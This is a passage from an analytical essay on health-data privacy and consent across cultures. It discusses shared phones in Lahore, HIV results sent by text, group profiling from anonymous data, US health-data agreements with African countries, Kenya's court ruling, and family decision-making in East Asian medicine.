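Suppose a clinic's software sends a young woman's HIV result to a phone she shares with her husband, his mother and his teenage brother. She has told nobody about the test. The three ideas give these verdicts:

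| What happens | Individual control | Contextual integrity | Relational privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her husband reads the result | Wrong, because she did not agree to it | Depends on whether people there expect husbands to learn such results, and from whom | No breach in the strong form; in the weak form it depends on the couple |
| His brother reads it while playing a game | Wrong, for the same reason | Wrong if a teenage in-law is not a proper recipient, as in most places | Probably wrong, since families have boundaries inside them too |
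| A neighbour reads it | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, because it has left the family |
| The software company sells it to her employer | Wrong, unless she validly agreed | Wrong even if she ticked a box, because clinics do not supply employers with HIV results | Wrong, and it harms the whole family |
| The clinic texts "please call us" and tells her in person | Right | Right | Right in the weak form; in the strong form the family may expect to hear too |

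The neighbour's reading and the sale to the employer are wrong under all three ideas, so a framework that forbids these can apply across cultures. The ideas differ over the people at home. If the message were about a pregnancy, contextual integrity might give a different answer, since in many places a husband and mother-in-law would expect that news. Individual control gives the same answer for both results. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the woman may have signed a form agreeing to text messages without thinking about who would be holding the phone.

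### Shared phones in South Asia

*Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) is a qualitative study of women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, where custom required them to share their phones with relatives and leave their digital activity open to inspection. Despite the paper's title, the women protected some of their privacy by locking their phones or particular apps, deleting content, using private modes, and avoiding some technology altogether. Sambasivan and colleagues call these practices performative because the women kept some privacy while still meeting the expectation of openness.

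Naveed, Naveed and colleagues (2022), in *Ask this from the person who has private stuff*, studied what people said and did about privacy. Between January and July 2021 they interviewed 17 men and 23 women from low-income areas of Lahore, Pakistan, most of whom had less than 12 years of schooling. The interviewers worked in Urdu and Punjabi, were usually the same sex as the participant, and in most cases met participants away from their families. Women with shared phones at first insisted that they had nothing to hide in their WhatsApp chats and that they did not use the delete function. When probed, many said that they deleted the chats they wanted to keep from the family. Of the 23 women, 12 did this.

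One woman was 18, newly married and four months pregnant. She messaged her elder sister about pains and discomfort, then deleted the conversation because her husband's younger brothers played games on the phone. She had considered setting a password but decided against it because the family would think she was locking them out. Deleting the chat also meant losing her sister's advice, and a patient in her position could lose a clinic's instructions in the same way.

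Participants hid their efforts to keep things private, and many of the women associated a wish for privacy with scandal. One said that people feel the need to hide something from their family only when they have done something "mysterious or wrong". The interviewers had to explain privacy to participants who did not readily understand the term. If a questionnaire asked these women whether they worried about privacy, someone who had recently deleted a chat to keep it private could easily answer no.

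Men shared their phones nearly as often as women (12 of 17, compared with 21 of 23), but more of them used app locks, which put a password on a single app. About ten men used these locks, compared with two women, and three men had locks disguised as a calculator or a clock. The men learned about them from friends, from other drivers waiting for passengers, and in phone shops, where the women seldom went. Although the women had more schooling on average, around six in ten had male relatives set up their privacy settings, and only one said that a relative had asked what she wanted. Many of the women may therefore have wanted privacy from the same relative who set up their phone.

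Naveed and colleagues conclude that contextual integrity is not enough on its own. The norms of a Lahore household may well allow a husband to read his wife's messages, but men largely set those norms, and designers who simply followed them would expose the women further. Nissenbaum's second step, evaluating whom an information flow serves, is meant to catch such cases, but it works only if someone asks the woman alone. The strong form of relational privacy faces the same objection because it doesn't specify who speaks for the family.

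The study recruited a small sample through personal contacts in one city, and participants may have tailored their answers to university researchers. But others have found similar habits. TARSHI's *On Knowing Too Much* describes women in rural Punjab who shared passwords with husbands, children and in-laws, and who considered a lock acceptable only against outsiders. In *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff*, Ahmed, Haque and colleagues (2019) designed a phone for Bangladesh with a shared account and a secret one, which suggests that people there also have things to keep from each other.

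Poverty explains part of the sharing. According to IFMR LEAD, many Indian households can buy only one smartphone, and women make up 77% of the country's users of shared devices. But cheaper phones would not remove the expectation that family members share them. Everyone in the Lahore study said they had a phone of their own, yet most turned out to share it. One 20-year-old's mother had told her that changing the password would mean she was hiding something.

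### Privacy from the family, by way of a company

Health chatbots give women in these households a new way to ask questions in private. For *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) built a menstrual health chatbot for students at public women's colleges in Lahore. They held workshops with 30 students and then let 13 use the chatbot for two weeks. Of the 13, six had a personal phone, four shared one with their mother, two shared one with a sister, and one did not say. The team chose WhatsApp partly because women already archived or deleted chats there. In the workshops, most students typed their questions to a chatbot rather than speaking them aloud. Some had avoided asking Snapchat's chatbot about menstruation because they suspected a man might be behind it.

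Their concern about a male listener would puzzle a privacy officer, who would worry about where the messages went. The messages passed through WhatsApp and the team's server to a model run by OpenAI. The researchers and a doctor read the logs with the students' permission. To keep a question from their mothers, the students had to let a company and several strangers handle it.

People elsewhere have made the same trade-off. *Technology-Assisted Interventions in the Delivery of HIV Prevention, Care, and Treatment Services*, a review of work in sub-Saharan Africa, includes a chatbot that guided rural adults through testing themselves for HIV. Users counted privacy among its advantages over seeing someone in person, and 79.2% rated the experience better than with a human counsellor. An ethics framework that considers only the information reaching the company would rightly class these tools as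 a privacy risk, but it would miss the protection they give users who are mainly concerned about what the clinic or household learns.

### HIV results and reminders by phone

Studies of HIV care by text message and automated call are closest to the example of the young woman's result, and they seem at first to contradict one another. *Patient and health-care worker experiences of an HIV viral load intervention* covered patients who received test results by text message, some of them in Gutu, Zimbabwe. Of those interviewed, 58% shared their phone. Health workers feared that relatives would read the messages, but patients did not raise this as a serious concern. *High acceptability for cell phone text messages to improve communication*, a survey of 50 HIV patients in rural Uganda, also found that worries about privacy were rare.

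Patients in Ethiopia were much more anxious about privacy. In *Acceptability and feasibility of short message service to improve ART medication adherence*, a widow said that only two of her five children knew her HIV status, and that someone might read her messages while the phone was charging. Another woman had not told her husband. Participants in a second Ethiopian study, *A Qualitative Evaluation of the Acceptability of an Interactive Voice Response System*, received phones for automated calls, and some moved the SIM card into their old handset so that nobody would ask about the new one. In South India, according to *The phone reminder is important, but will others get to know*, patients kept the phone with them on the days the clinic called and told curious relatives that the call was from the mobile company.

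Patients' worry about privacy seems to depend less on their country than on who already knows their status. All the participants in the Zimbabwean study said that the person they shared a phone with knew their status, while the anxious Ethiopian patients had told few people or none. *Using Social Media and Technology to Communicate in Pediatric HIV Research* describes the same worry among young American adults who had HIV from birth. They passed their phones around among friends and feared that an alert from the study would reveal their status.

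People may share health information with some of those around them and keep it from others. *Home-based HIV counseling and testing*, a study in eastern Uganda, found that more than three-quarters of clients had told someone their result, most often a spouse or partner. Yet 69% of the women and 61% of the men said they generally kept their status confidential, and nearly half had been asked by a neighbour whether they had taken the test.

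Locking relatives out by default could also do harm. *Developing SMS Content to Promote Papanicolaou Triage Among Women*, a study of messages sent after a home test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, found that relatives often helped women access the information on their phones. The safest design may be a neutral first message, with the result behind a password that the patient can share with whomever she likes. *Ethical Implications of eHealth Tools for Delivering STI/HIV Laboratory Results* reviewed 11 tools for sending results, five of which required a password.

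### Fourteen experts on what the words mean

Unlike the behavioural studies above, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, asked what the words of AI ethics mean in different places. They identified 62 people who knew both AI and a particular culture well. Seventeen agreed to take part and 14 completed an interview: three from Bangladesh, two each from Nigeria and New Zealand, and one each from Ghana, Kenya, Zambia, Mexico, Jamaica, France and the United States. In video calls of 45 to 60 minutes, the interviewers asked these experts to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context". They then asked about other local values, the risks and benefits of AI, and how to govern it.

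Participants in Oguine and colleagues' study described privacy as collective and negotiated within families and communities. One participant rejected the assumption that marginalised communities do not value privacy. They contrasted a Western concern for "my privacy" with the extended Māori family, which speaks of "us, rather than I", and complained that privacy laws "only recognize the individual". Participants also said that people often share data because they know and trust the recipient, and rely less on formal consent.

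*Transparency* meant being able to question a decision and trace who was responsible for it. A Jamaican scholar distrusted AI because "you can't see it, you can't touch it". Another participant described farmers who asked how a system knew that rain was coming. Because nobody could tell them, they became uneasy about sharing their data.

In the paper, *explicability* means explanations that people can follow, and it required local languages and familiar references. A research fellow in New Zealand said that AI gives confident answers that can be checked only by someone who already knows the answer. Clinicians elsewhere could make the same complaint, which hardly depends on culture.

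Oguine and colleagues call the difference between the intended meaning of a global principle and how people understand it locally a *translation gap*. In their model, people interpret a principle through their culture, history, infrastructure and institutions. If their interpretation diverges from the intended meaning, rules based on that meaning may not work as intended. The experts did not reject the principles. In the Lahore interviews, for example, the word "privacy" suggested guilt to women who wanted privacy.

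However, the model counts infrastructure among the things that shape meaning, which makes it hard to tell whether people understand a norm differently or lack the means to meet it. One participant said that a service can't be called fair if people cannot access it. That is a complaint about shortage, which people with quite different ideas of fairness could share.

The evidence on privacy is also thin. The participants were experts, not patients, and none had health listed as an area of expertise. Asking people to define a value in terms of their culture also encourages them to stress differences. Both quotations about collective privacy are attributed to P9, listed in the participant table as an academic from Bangladesh, yet the speaker talks about Māori culture and says "we". Other P9 quotations, such as one about women covering their faces, would fit Bangladesh better. The speaker may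 have been borrowing an example, or a New Zealander's words may have been given the wrong number. If the number is wrong, the paper quotes nobody from a poorer country on collective privacy.

Oguine and colleagues acknowledge that their experts do not represent whole cultures, and they call for research with non-experts. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Baka, Krischer and colleagues, 2026), a study closer to medicine, has a different emphasis. It draws on interviews with 21 researchers and innovators who worked on health AI in 13 countries. When asked about ethics, many of them first mentioned privacy, consent and data ownership. They may have learned these terms from international funders, but they did not treat them as foreign.

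### Does privacy matter less, or do people seek it from someone else?

*Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI* (Okolo, 2023) links device sharing to cultures that put collective interests above individual privacy. Some of the evidence fits this reading. Eleven of the 23 Lahore women did not report deleting chats, and one with a small child said she would never need a phone lock because she wanted her husband to have ready access. She may have meant it, and it would be condescending to assume that every woman who says she has no secrets is hiding something.

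The other reading is that people want privacy but seek it from different people and by more discreet means. This explains more of what the researchers saw, including the deleted chats, the disguised locks and the calls taken out of earshot, as well as why the Zimbabwean patients were relaxed and the Ethiopian ones were not. If collective values had made people indifferent to privacy, it should not have mattered much whether a husband already knew. The patients seem to have wanted to choose which relatives to tell, which is close to Westin's idea of privacy as control. That supports the weak form of relational privacy. The evidence here for the strong form, in which the family is entitled to know, is mostly the testimony of physicians and experts.

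Wanting privacy from one's family is not unique to the Global South either. Naveed and colleagues cite earlier research in which Western users worried more about people close to them getting into their phones than about strangers. *From Literature to ReWA* (2025), a review of research on reproductive health technology, describes users in the Global North who turned to encryption after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion. They feared what apps might reveal about them, and the law had changed the harm such data could do to them. Women in Lahore hid WhatsApp updates from employers as well as relatives. People guard against whoever can hurt them, and who that is depends on the law and the household as much as on culture.

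Broader comparisons also show no clear divide between Western and non-Western countries. *Privacy concerns regarding personal health information in Myanmar* surveyed 424 mostly urban and well-educated respondents and found moderate concern, similar to New Zealand and lower than in the United States, South Africa and Ghana. Respondents worried less about the collection of their data than about errors, misuse and access. ChatGPT logs also differed widely between two countries of the Global South. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found high-risk health data in 5.5% of Brazilian conversations and no privacy risk in 86.3% of Pakistani ones. Pakistani users may be more guarded, or they may have used the chatbot for other things.

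In practice, frameworks prepare clinics for the wrong threat to privacy. The IAC briefing covers how the hospital handles data, but it has no step in which the practitioner asks who else picks up the patient's phone, which messages would be safe to send there, and whether a relative should receive them too.

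## Who should control health data that comes from a whole community?

The patients in Lahore, Zimbabwe and Ethiopia were deciding who could see one person's result. Developers of medical AI want thousands of records and seldom care whose they are. The names are usually removed, and most data protection laws let developers use truly anonymous records without asking anyone. Consent and anonymisation protect individuals, but anonymous records can still describe a district or an ethnic group in detail.

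### A label without names

Suppose a health ministry gives a developer 100,000 anonymous tuberculosis test results, each listed with only the person's district, age band and sex. In one northern district, 300 of the 10,000 people tested had the disease (3%), compared with 900 of the 90,000 tested elsewhere (1%). The developer's model therefore scores people from the northern district as three times as likely to have tuberculosis, and an employer buys the scores to screen job applicants.

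Healthy applicants from the north lose jobs even though nobody has identified a patient and 97 in 100 of the people tested there did not have tuberculosis. The district's tuberculosis label also affects people who were never in the data, including newcomers and those who refused the test. Individual consent can't prevent this, because if one patient with a positive result withdraws her record, the district's rate falls only from 3% to 2.99% (299 of 9,999 people).

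Better anonymisation doesn't help either. Under differential privacy, one of the strictest standards, the results of an analysis must be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. Formally, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Here *M* is the method of analysis, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. An analyst can meet the standard for a count by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the average size is 10 cases, so the north's 300 cases might appear as 290 or 310. The rate is still about 3%, so the north keeps its label. The computer scientists who devised the standard intended it to hide the patients while preserving the pattern.

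The label may also be wrong. If northern clinics tested only people with a long cough, while clinics elsewhere tested every new factory worker, testing policy alone could explain the gap. Once the employer attaches the score to a named applicant, she may have a legal right to contest the decision, but winning would not change the district's score.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has argued that groups need their own right to privacy, because people who build profiles are interested in a type of person, not in any particular member. One difficulty is that a district may have a council to exercise the right, but people aged 30 to 45 who buy cough syrup at night do not even know they are a group. A sceptic could also say that when an employer rejects an applicant because of a group profile, the wrong lies in the rejection, which is a matter for discrimination law. Discrimination law is enough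 if it covers the category and the applicant can find out why she was rejected. Many laws cover ethnicity but not place of residence, even where a district's name reveals most residents' ethnicity.

Forbidding the analysis would also have a drawback, since the ministry could use the same pattern to send more X-ray vans north. The important question is who decides how others may use it. In *The Ubuntu Way* (2024), Odero, Nderitu and colleagues argue that research ethics is poorly equipped for such questions because it centres on the individual participant. They also consider harms to communities, nations and the environment, such as short pilot projects that never become part of a country's health system. Their alternative draws on Ubuntu, a southern African outlook in which a person becomes a person through relations with others. On this view, researchers who harm a community have failed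 its members, even if every member signed a consent form.

### The charge of extraction

Some critics see a larger pattern, which they call data colonialism. Kakraba, Agyemang and Srivastav (2026), in *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health*, compare the flow of health data from poorer to richer countries with the nineteenth-century trade in rubber and gold. Their best-known example is the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when laboratories sequenced viruses from patients and shared the sequences through international databases. African institutions gained little ownership of the resulting intellectual property and had limited access to sequencing equipment.

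The design of Ervebo, the first widely licensed Ebola vaccine, did not depend on the West African samples, because the vaccine uses a protein from a virus collected in 1995 in Kikwit, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. The charge fits a treatment from the American company Regeneron better. In 2019, Edward Hammond reported for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, that Regeneron had worked from a published sequence of a virus from a patient in Guinea. The company therefore did not need the physical sample or have to accept the benefit-sharing terms attached to it.

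Kakraba and colleagues also object to a trial in Nairobi, where clinicians used an assistant built on OpenAI's models. Diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13% across nearly 40,000 visits, but Kenya gained no ownership of the model. Their claim that patients' records helped train it is doubtful, because OpenAI's standard terms rule out training on business customers' data unless those customers agree. If the records weren't used for training, the clinics look more like a hospital that buys a scanner without owning any of the manufacturer. The charge of extraction is strongest where the data helped to make the product.

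The main objection to keeping health data in the country is that it leaves local patients with models trained on other people. Kakraba and colleagues themselves provide evidence for this. Pneumonia algorithms designed for rich countries miss cases in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients may also have malaria, and skin-disease tools are less accurate on darker skin because most training images show lighter skin. Developers can't fix either problem without data from affected patients. If a country keeps its records but lacks the computers and specialists to use them, its patients gain nothing from the restriction.

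Kakraba and colleagues propose federated learning as a way out:

1. A central server sends a model to each hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records.
3. The hospitals send back only the changes to the model.
4. The server combines these changes, often by averaging them, and sends out the improved version.

The hospitals repeat the cycle until the model works well enough, and no patient record leaves its hospital. They need computing power and an agreement on who governs the shared model. Federated learning also does not stop a model from labelling a whole group. The tuberculosis model would learn that the northern district is high-risk just as well if every record stayed in the district.

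### Three collective remedies

Indigenous peoples have developed the most detailed rules for collective control. In Canada, First Nations use the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three easier to enforce. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles as a complement to the scientific norm that data should be easy to find and reuse. Applied to the northern district, they would work roughly as follows:

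- *Collective benefit*: the district gains something from the analysis, such as the X-ray vans.
- *Authority to control*: a body that represents the district can set conditions on the use of the data or refuse it.
- *Responsibility*: the developer reports back on how it has used the data and helps local people acquire the skills to analyse them.
- *Ethics*: the people concerned judge the harms and benefits, including future uses such as the sale of scores to employers.

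The case of the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona, shows why a representative body matters. Members gave blood for diabetes research, and scientists also used it to study schizophrenia and the people's migration history. In 2010 Arizona State University settled the dispute with a payment and returned the samples. The Havasupai had a tribal government to pursue the claim, but many districts and ethnic groups have no such body or have several that compete. The principles also have no legal force unless a law or contract adopts them. The next section considers whether a community's permission can supplement or replace a patient's own.

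*Data sovereignty* is the authority of a community or state over data that come from its people. Usually a government exercises it, by requiring hospitals to store records within the country and deciding who may send them abroad. Scientific networks can exercise similar authority. H3Africa, a genomics consortium, set up regional sample stores in West, East and southern Africa, with data governance committees led by African scientists. This moved control to the continent, but a committee of scientists still doesn't represent the patients.

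*Benefit-sharing terms* set out what the supplier receives in return. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty on genetic resources, a user may need the supplying country's permission and then negotiates terms with it. In June 2026, WHO members were still negotiating the details of a system for pathogens under the pandemic agreement they adopted in May 2025. Under that agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as donations.

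Neither scheme covers ordinary patient records, so a ministry that shares them has to bargain for its own terms, such as free use of the finished model, royalties or computing equipment. Kakraba and colleagues ask whether data that improve a model by 20% should earn 20% of the revenue. That 20% would be hard to establish, because how much one data set improves a model depends on what other data the developer has. The parties also have to settle the terms before anyone knows what the product will be worth, which favours the side that can wait longer.

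### What the law requires in four countries

Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and India all have general data protection laws. India's is looser, while the other three broadly follow the European model, in which an organisation needs a legal ground to use personal data, health data get extra protection, and a regulator oversees the system.

| | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
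| Main law | Data Protection Act 2019; Digital Health Act 2023 | Data Protection Act 2023 | Protection of Personal Information Act 2013, enforceable since 2021 | Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023; main duties due to begin in May 2027 |
| Health data | Sensitive | Sensitive | Special category | No separate category |
| Transfer abroad | Health data stay in Kenya, with limited exceptions such as medical travel | Needs adequate protection at the destination, consent or another listed ground | Similar to Nigeria; some transfers of health data need the regulator's prior approval | Allowed unless the government restricts the destination |
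| Compared with European law | Close, but stricter on storage | Close | Close, but also protects companies | Looser, with wide exemptions for the state |
| Who has rights | Individuals | Individuals | Individuals and legal entities | Individuals |

None of these laws gives rights to a district or an ethnic group as such. South Africa's comes closest, because a community that has formed a trust or association may be a legal entity with rights over information about itself. In India, a government committee proposed in 2020 that communities should have rights over non-personal data, exercised by trustees, but the 2023 Act did not include this. The Act also exempts research and statistics that meet official standards, provided nobody uses the data for a decision specific to one person, so research that labels a whole district could be exempt.

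The gap comes from the European model, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to anonymous information either. On this point, critics who say data protection law is too individualistic for Africa or India have identified a weakness that also affects Europeans.

Kenya has enforced its law against foreign companies. Munga and Mosero (2026), in *Kenya’s Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, report that Worldcoin, a company linked to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, collected biometric data from around 300,000 Kenyans. In 2025 a court ordered Worldcoin to delete the data. Gitonga reports in *Court blocks Rology operations over health data compliance failures* that another court halted the medical firm Rology's work over its compliance with health data rules.

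### The American health agreements

These laws faced their hardest test from the United States government. After dismantling its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, it began to negotiate health agreements directly with other governments under its "America First Global Health Strategy". By 19 November 2026, 36 countries, most of them African, had signed, according to Think Global Health. The 35 deals with known budgets are worth at least $26.7 billion, and the recipient governments are to pay about 40% of that.

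Human Rights Watch (2026) compared the agreements with Ethiopia, Kenya, Liberia, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda. All seven give American officials access to data for audits, at up to 5% of health facilities in most of the countries. They also require data showing that the countries comply with the Helms Amendment, an American law that bars the use of foreign aid to pay for abortion as family planning. Mozambique, Rwanda and Liberia agreed to provide "any data" requested for this purpose, without explicit privacy safeguards, and a government that fails to comply could lose its aid. Mozambique and Liberia have no comprehensive data protection law.

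Uganda's separate data agreement has drawn particular criticism. ProPublica found that it gives the United States direct, real-time access to nine health data systems for seven years, including the one that manages electronic medical records. The agreement calls for sharing only aggregated data with identifying details removed, but it also requires Uganda to give American officials and contractors logins or other secure access. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, asks whether the systems can supply anonymous data. The State Department replied that it receives no personally identifiable information and shares only the kinds of aggregated data that programmes against HIV and malaria have used for years.

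Some governments also agreed to share samples. Nigeria's agreement requires it to start sending requested specimens and genetic sequences of dangerous new pathogens within five days, according to allAfrica's *Kenyan Court Voids $2.45 Billion U.S. Health Deal* (2026). In return, Nigeria was promised donations and priority access to medical products developed from its samples. ProPublica found weaker terms in five other specimen agreements, under which the United States would prioritise a country's request only after meeting American needs. Kenya said it had refused to sign any specimen-sharing agreement (Jerving, 2025).

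Three countries turned down the initial deals. The head of Ghana's data protection commission said that American entities would have gained access to sensitive health data without the necessary safeguards, according to Newsday. Zimbabwe left the talks over similar concerns, and Zambia also objected to American demands for access to its minerals. Refusing was expensive, and ProPublica describes the loss of aid in these countries as already devastating. The Institute for Security Studies' *Trump's African health strategy falters* urges governments to consider the alternatives before they reject the strategy. Poor disease surveillance can also hurt neighbouring countries. During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, five of its nine neighbours had no agreement with the United States.

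Much of the dispute has been about whether someone could use AI to identify the anonymous patients. That risk is real, but the harm in the tuberculosis example does not depend on identifying anyone. Ssekamwa wonders whether the United States could deny him a visa because of his health. Officials could also tighten visa rules for a whole region with a high rate of disease, using only the aggregated figures that the agreements openly provide.

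### The Kenyan court case

Kenya signed first, on 4 December 2025. The United States promised $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya committed $850 million of its own. According to *Kenya's High Court Rules US Health MOU Is ‘Unconstitutional’* (Cullinan, 2026), an earlier draft would have given the United States unrestricted access to Kenya's health data, but after a public outcry the signed version included a promise to follow Kenyan law.

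In *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2025) explain that the accompanying data agreement limits sharing to aggregated data "to the maximum extent practical" and leaves Kenya the sole owner. But they found no clear way for Kenya to check what the United States does with the data or to make sure it deletes them, a situation they call ownership without control.

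A consumer federation and a senator, Okiya Omtatah, sued over the U.S. health funding deal. The federation argued that no Kenyan court or regulator could recall the data once it was abroad, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026). The High Court suspended the data transfers in December 2025 and then the whole deal. Capital FM (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026. On 8 December 2026, High Court judge Patricia Nyaundi declared both agreements void. She refused a 30-day suspension of her ruling, and the government said it would comply and appeal, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Court nullifies US$2.5b 'America First' health deal* (2026).

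Reports differ on how far the ruling goes. KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), from the legal rights group where Maleche and Wafula work, reports that the ruling rests on Article 10 of the constitution, which covers public participation, transparency and accountability. The judge held that the executive "cannot commit the people of Kenya" to such an agreement without meaningful participation. allAfrica's *Kenya to Appeal Ruling Declaring US Health Deal Unconstitutional* (2026) adds that the court found inadequate safeguards for sensitive medical information. If the process was the only fault, the government could consult the public and sign the same data terms again.

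### Does state control protect communities?

State control gives communities some protection against foreign governments and companies. Ghana refused the US State Department, which a village can't do. Governments that negotiated after the outcry in Kenya got shorter terms and more protections, according to an analysis by the advocacy group Public Citizen that ProPublica reviewed.

It offers much less protection against the state itself. An American spokesperson reassured Kenyans that their data were "owned by the Kenyan government", allAfrica reported, but many of the people suing objected to what that government had done. Kenya's data protection commissioner, whose office is supposed to check the government, joined the attorney general in asking the court to delay its ruling. In African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026), Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of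 Bath asks whether a government has the right to give away data that its people created.

For some groups, the main danger is their own government. Ugandan courts can impose life imprisonment for same-sex conduct, and Nigerian federal law allows up to 14 years. Human Rights Watch notes that community organisations have often been the only safe place for people whom the law treats as criminals to get care, while the new agreements send aid through governments. If HIV records move from a community clinic to a national system, they may be better protected from a foreign buyer but more exposed to the police. Maleche and colleagues want the law to keep health data from law enforcement, immigration authorities and employers, and they want independent audits in which marginalised communities take part.

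In Kenya, the protection came from people who could take their own government to court. That protection was fragile, because the consumer federation later tried to withdraw its petition. allAfrica reported that the court refused the withdrawal after the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, objected. Public participation gives communities a chance to object before their data leave the country. But it would not give the northern district a say over how an employer later uses its score, unless the agreement or a law also restricted uses of the data that affect whole groups.

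## Does individual informed consent work where families or communities decide?

A ministry or council can negotiate over a whole district's data, but a health worker still has to ask someone whether software may read a patient's X-ray. Most frameworks, including IAC, are based on the assumption that patients hear the facts and decide for themselves. In many families, relatives expect to be told first and to decide together. In some villages, a health worker may not ask a woman for consent until a chief and her husband have agreed.

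### What consent consists of

One part of consent can fail while the others hold. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes five parts: capacity, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the decision itself, which ethicists often call authorisation. Capacity is the mental ability to decide, which most adult patients have. The other four can each change when relatives or leaders take part. Suppose software has marked a woman's chest X-ray as probable tuberculosis, and the clinic wants to treat her and keep the image for training.

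| Part of consent | What it requires | What may change when others take part |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The clinician gives her the relevant facts | Relatives hear first and soften or withhold the result; a chief hears about the project, not about her lungs |
| Understanding | She grasps the facts and what they mean for her | A son with more schooling explains the software better than the nurse, or leaves out what he thinks would upset her |
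| Voluntariness | Nobody forces or manipulates her | Relatives help her stand up to the clinic, but she may depend on them for food and housing |
| Authorisation | She says yes or no | Someone else's yes comes before hers, or replaces it |

Few people object when a son explains medical information to a parent. People disagree about who should be told the medical news and whose consent should count, and their views on one question don't always predict their views on the other.

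### Who should hear, and who should decide?

Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) provide the clearest comparison in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*. They interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The interviewers shared the ethnic background of the people they interviewed and spoke to each one in private. They described a patient whose cancer had spread and could not be cured.

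| Answer | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| The doctor should tell the patient that they will probably die | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| The patient should decide about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

In all four groups, at least 90% wanted the doctor to tell the family, but the groups disagreed about whether the doctor should also tell the patient. Among Korean Americans, 57% wanted the family to make decisions about life support, as did 45% of Mexican Americans.

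Poor access to care does not explain the pattern, at least in Los Angeles, because difficulty getting appointments or paying for care was unrelated to people's answers. Ethnicity was the strongest predictor even when Blackhall and colleagues accounted for education and income. But ethnicity is a poor guide to any one person's views. A doctor who withheld cancer diagnoses from all Korean American patients would have gone against the views of nearly half the Korean Americans in the survey.

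Views on disclosure and on who should decide also varied separately. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with "Anglos" were more likely than other Mexican Americans to favour telling the patient the diagnosis (83% and 60%), but no more likely to favour letting the patient decide about life support (36% and 42%, not a significant difference).

The survey is more than thirty years old, its respondents were elderly, and they were judging a hypothetical patient. Younger people in Seoul or Mexico City may well answer differently now. Blackhall and colleagues' advice is less dated than their percentages. They suggest that doctors ask each patient whether she wants to receive information and make decisions herself or leave both to her family.

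### Family-determination in East Asia

The philosopher Ruiping Fan argues in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997) that the Western and East Asian principles of autonomy share no content, however abstract. The Western principle requires self-determination, lets each person define what is good for her, and values independence. The East Asian principle requires the family to decide, treats the good as objective, and values "harmonious dependence". If Fan is right, WHO's experts are wrong to think that one principle of autonomy applies everywhere and only its implementation varies.

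Fan (2015), in *Informed Consent*, sets out how this works at the bedside:

- The patient and the family share authority, and the patient has no individual right to shut the family out.
- If they disagree, no fixed rule settles it. The doctor backs whichever side better protects the patient's medical interests.
- Unless the case is urgent, the others must persuade the patient and may not coerce her.
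- The patient's right to the truth is a fallback. The doctor must tell her if the relatives don't seem to care about her best interests, or if their decision goes against her medical interests.

His main argument is that involving relatives should make a patient's decision more autonomous. He holds that a choice is autonomous only if it fits the person's settled values and plans. Serious illness can leave a patient frightened and confused, while her relatives know her history and can tell when a choice is out of character.

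This is a good argument for consulting the family, but it does not show that she must include them. Relatives who know her life story well can still want something different from what she wants. Fan himself mentions Chinese families who kept permanently unconscious patients on ventilators for years because the patients' state privileges continued while they were "alive". He replies that abuse can occur under individual consent too.

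The argument is weakest where relatives conceal the diagnosis. Fan discusses a Chinese woman who hid her husband's cancer from him because she feared he would lose the will to fight it. The case was widely admired in mainland China, but the husband could hardly share authority over a decision he did not know about.

Blackhall and colleagues advise asking the patient first, but this does not satisfy defenders of the family model either. Ryan Nash, an American contributor to Fan's volume, objects that asking the individual already applies the individualist system. He has a point, but someone has to be asked first, and starting with the relatives is no more neutral.

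Views also differ within East Asian societies. Shui Chuen Lee, from Taiwan, considers a switch to the individual model there unworkable. Yet *Asian Bioethics in the 21st Century* names family paternalism as the biggest obstacle to self-determination at the end of life in Taiwan. In *對自主的再思考* ("Rethinking Autonomy"), a member of a Taiwanese hospital ethics committee worries that family decision-making may become patriarchal and put harmful pressure on patients.

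Taiwan's Patient Right to Autonomy Act, passed in 2015, normally requires a close relative to attend when someone plans their future care, but it forbids relatives to obstruct the patient's choice. *On Taiwan Patient Right to Autonomy Act* lists the law's three aims: respect for the patient's autonomy, a good death, and better relations between doctors and patients.

### Husbands, household heads and chiefs

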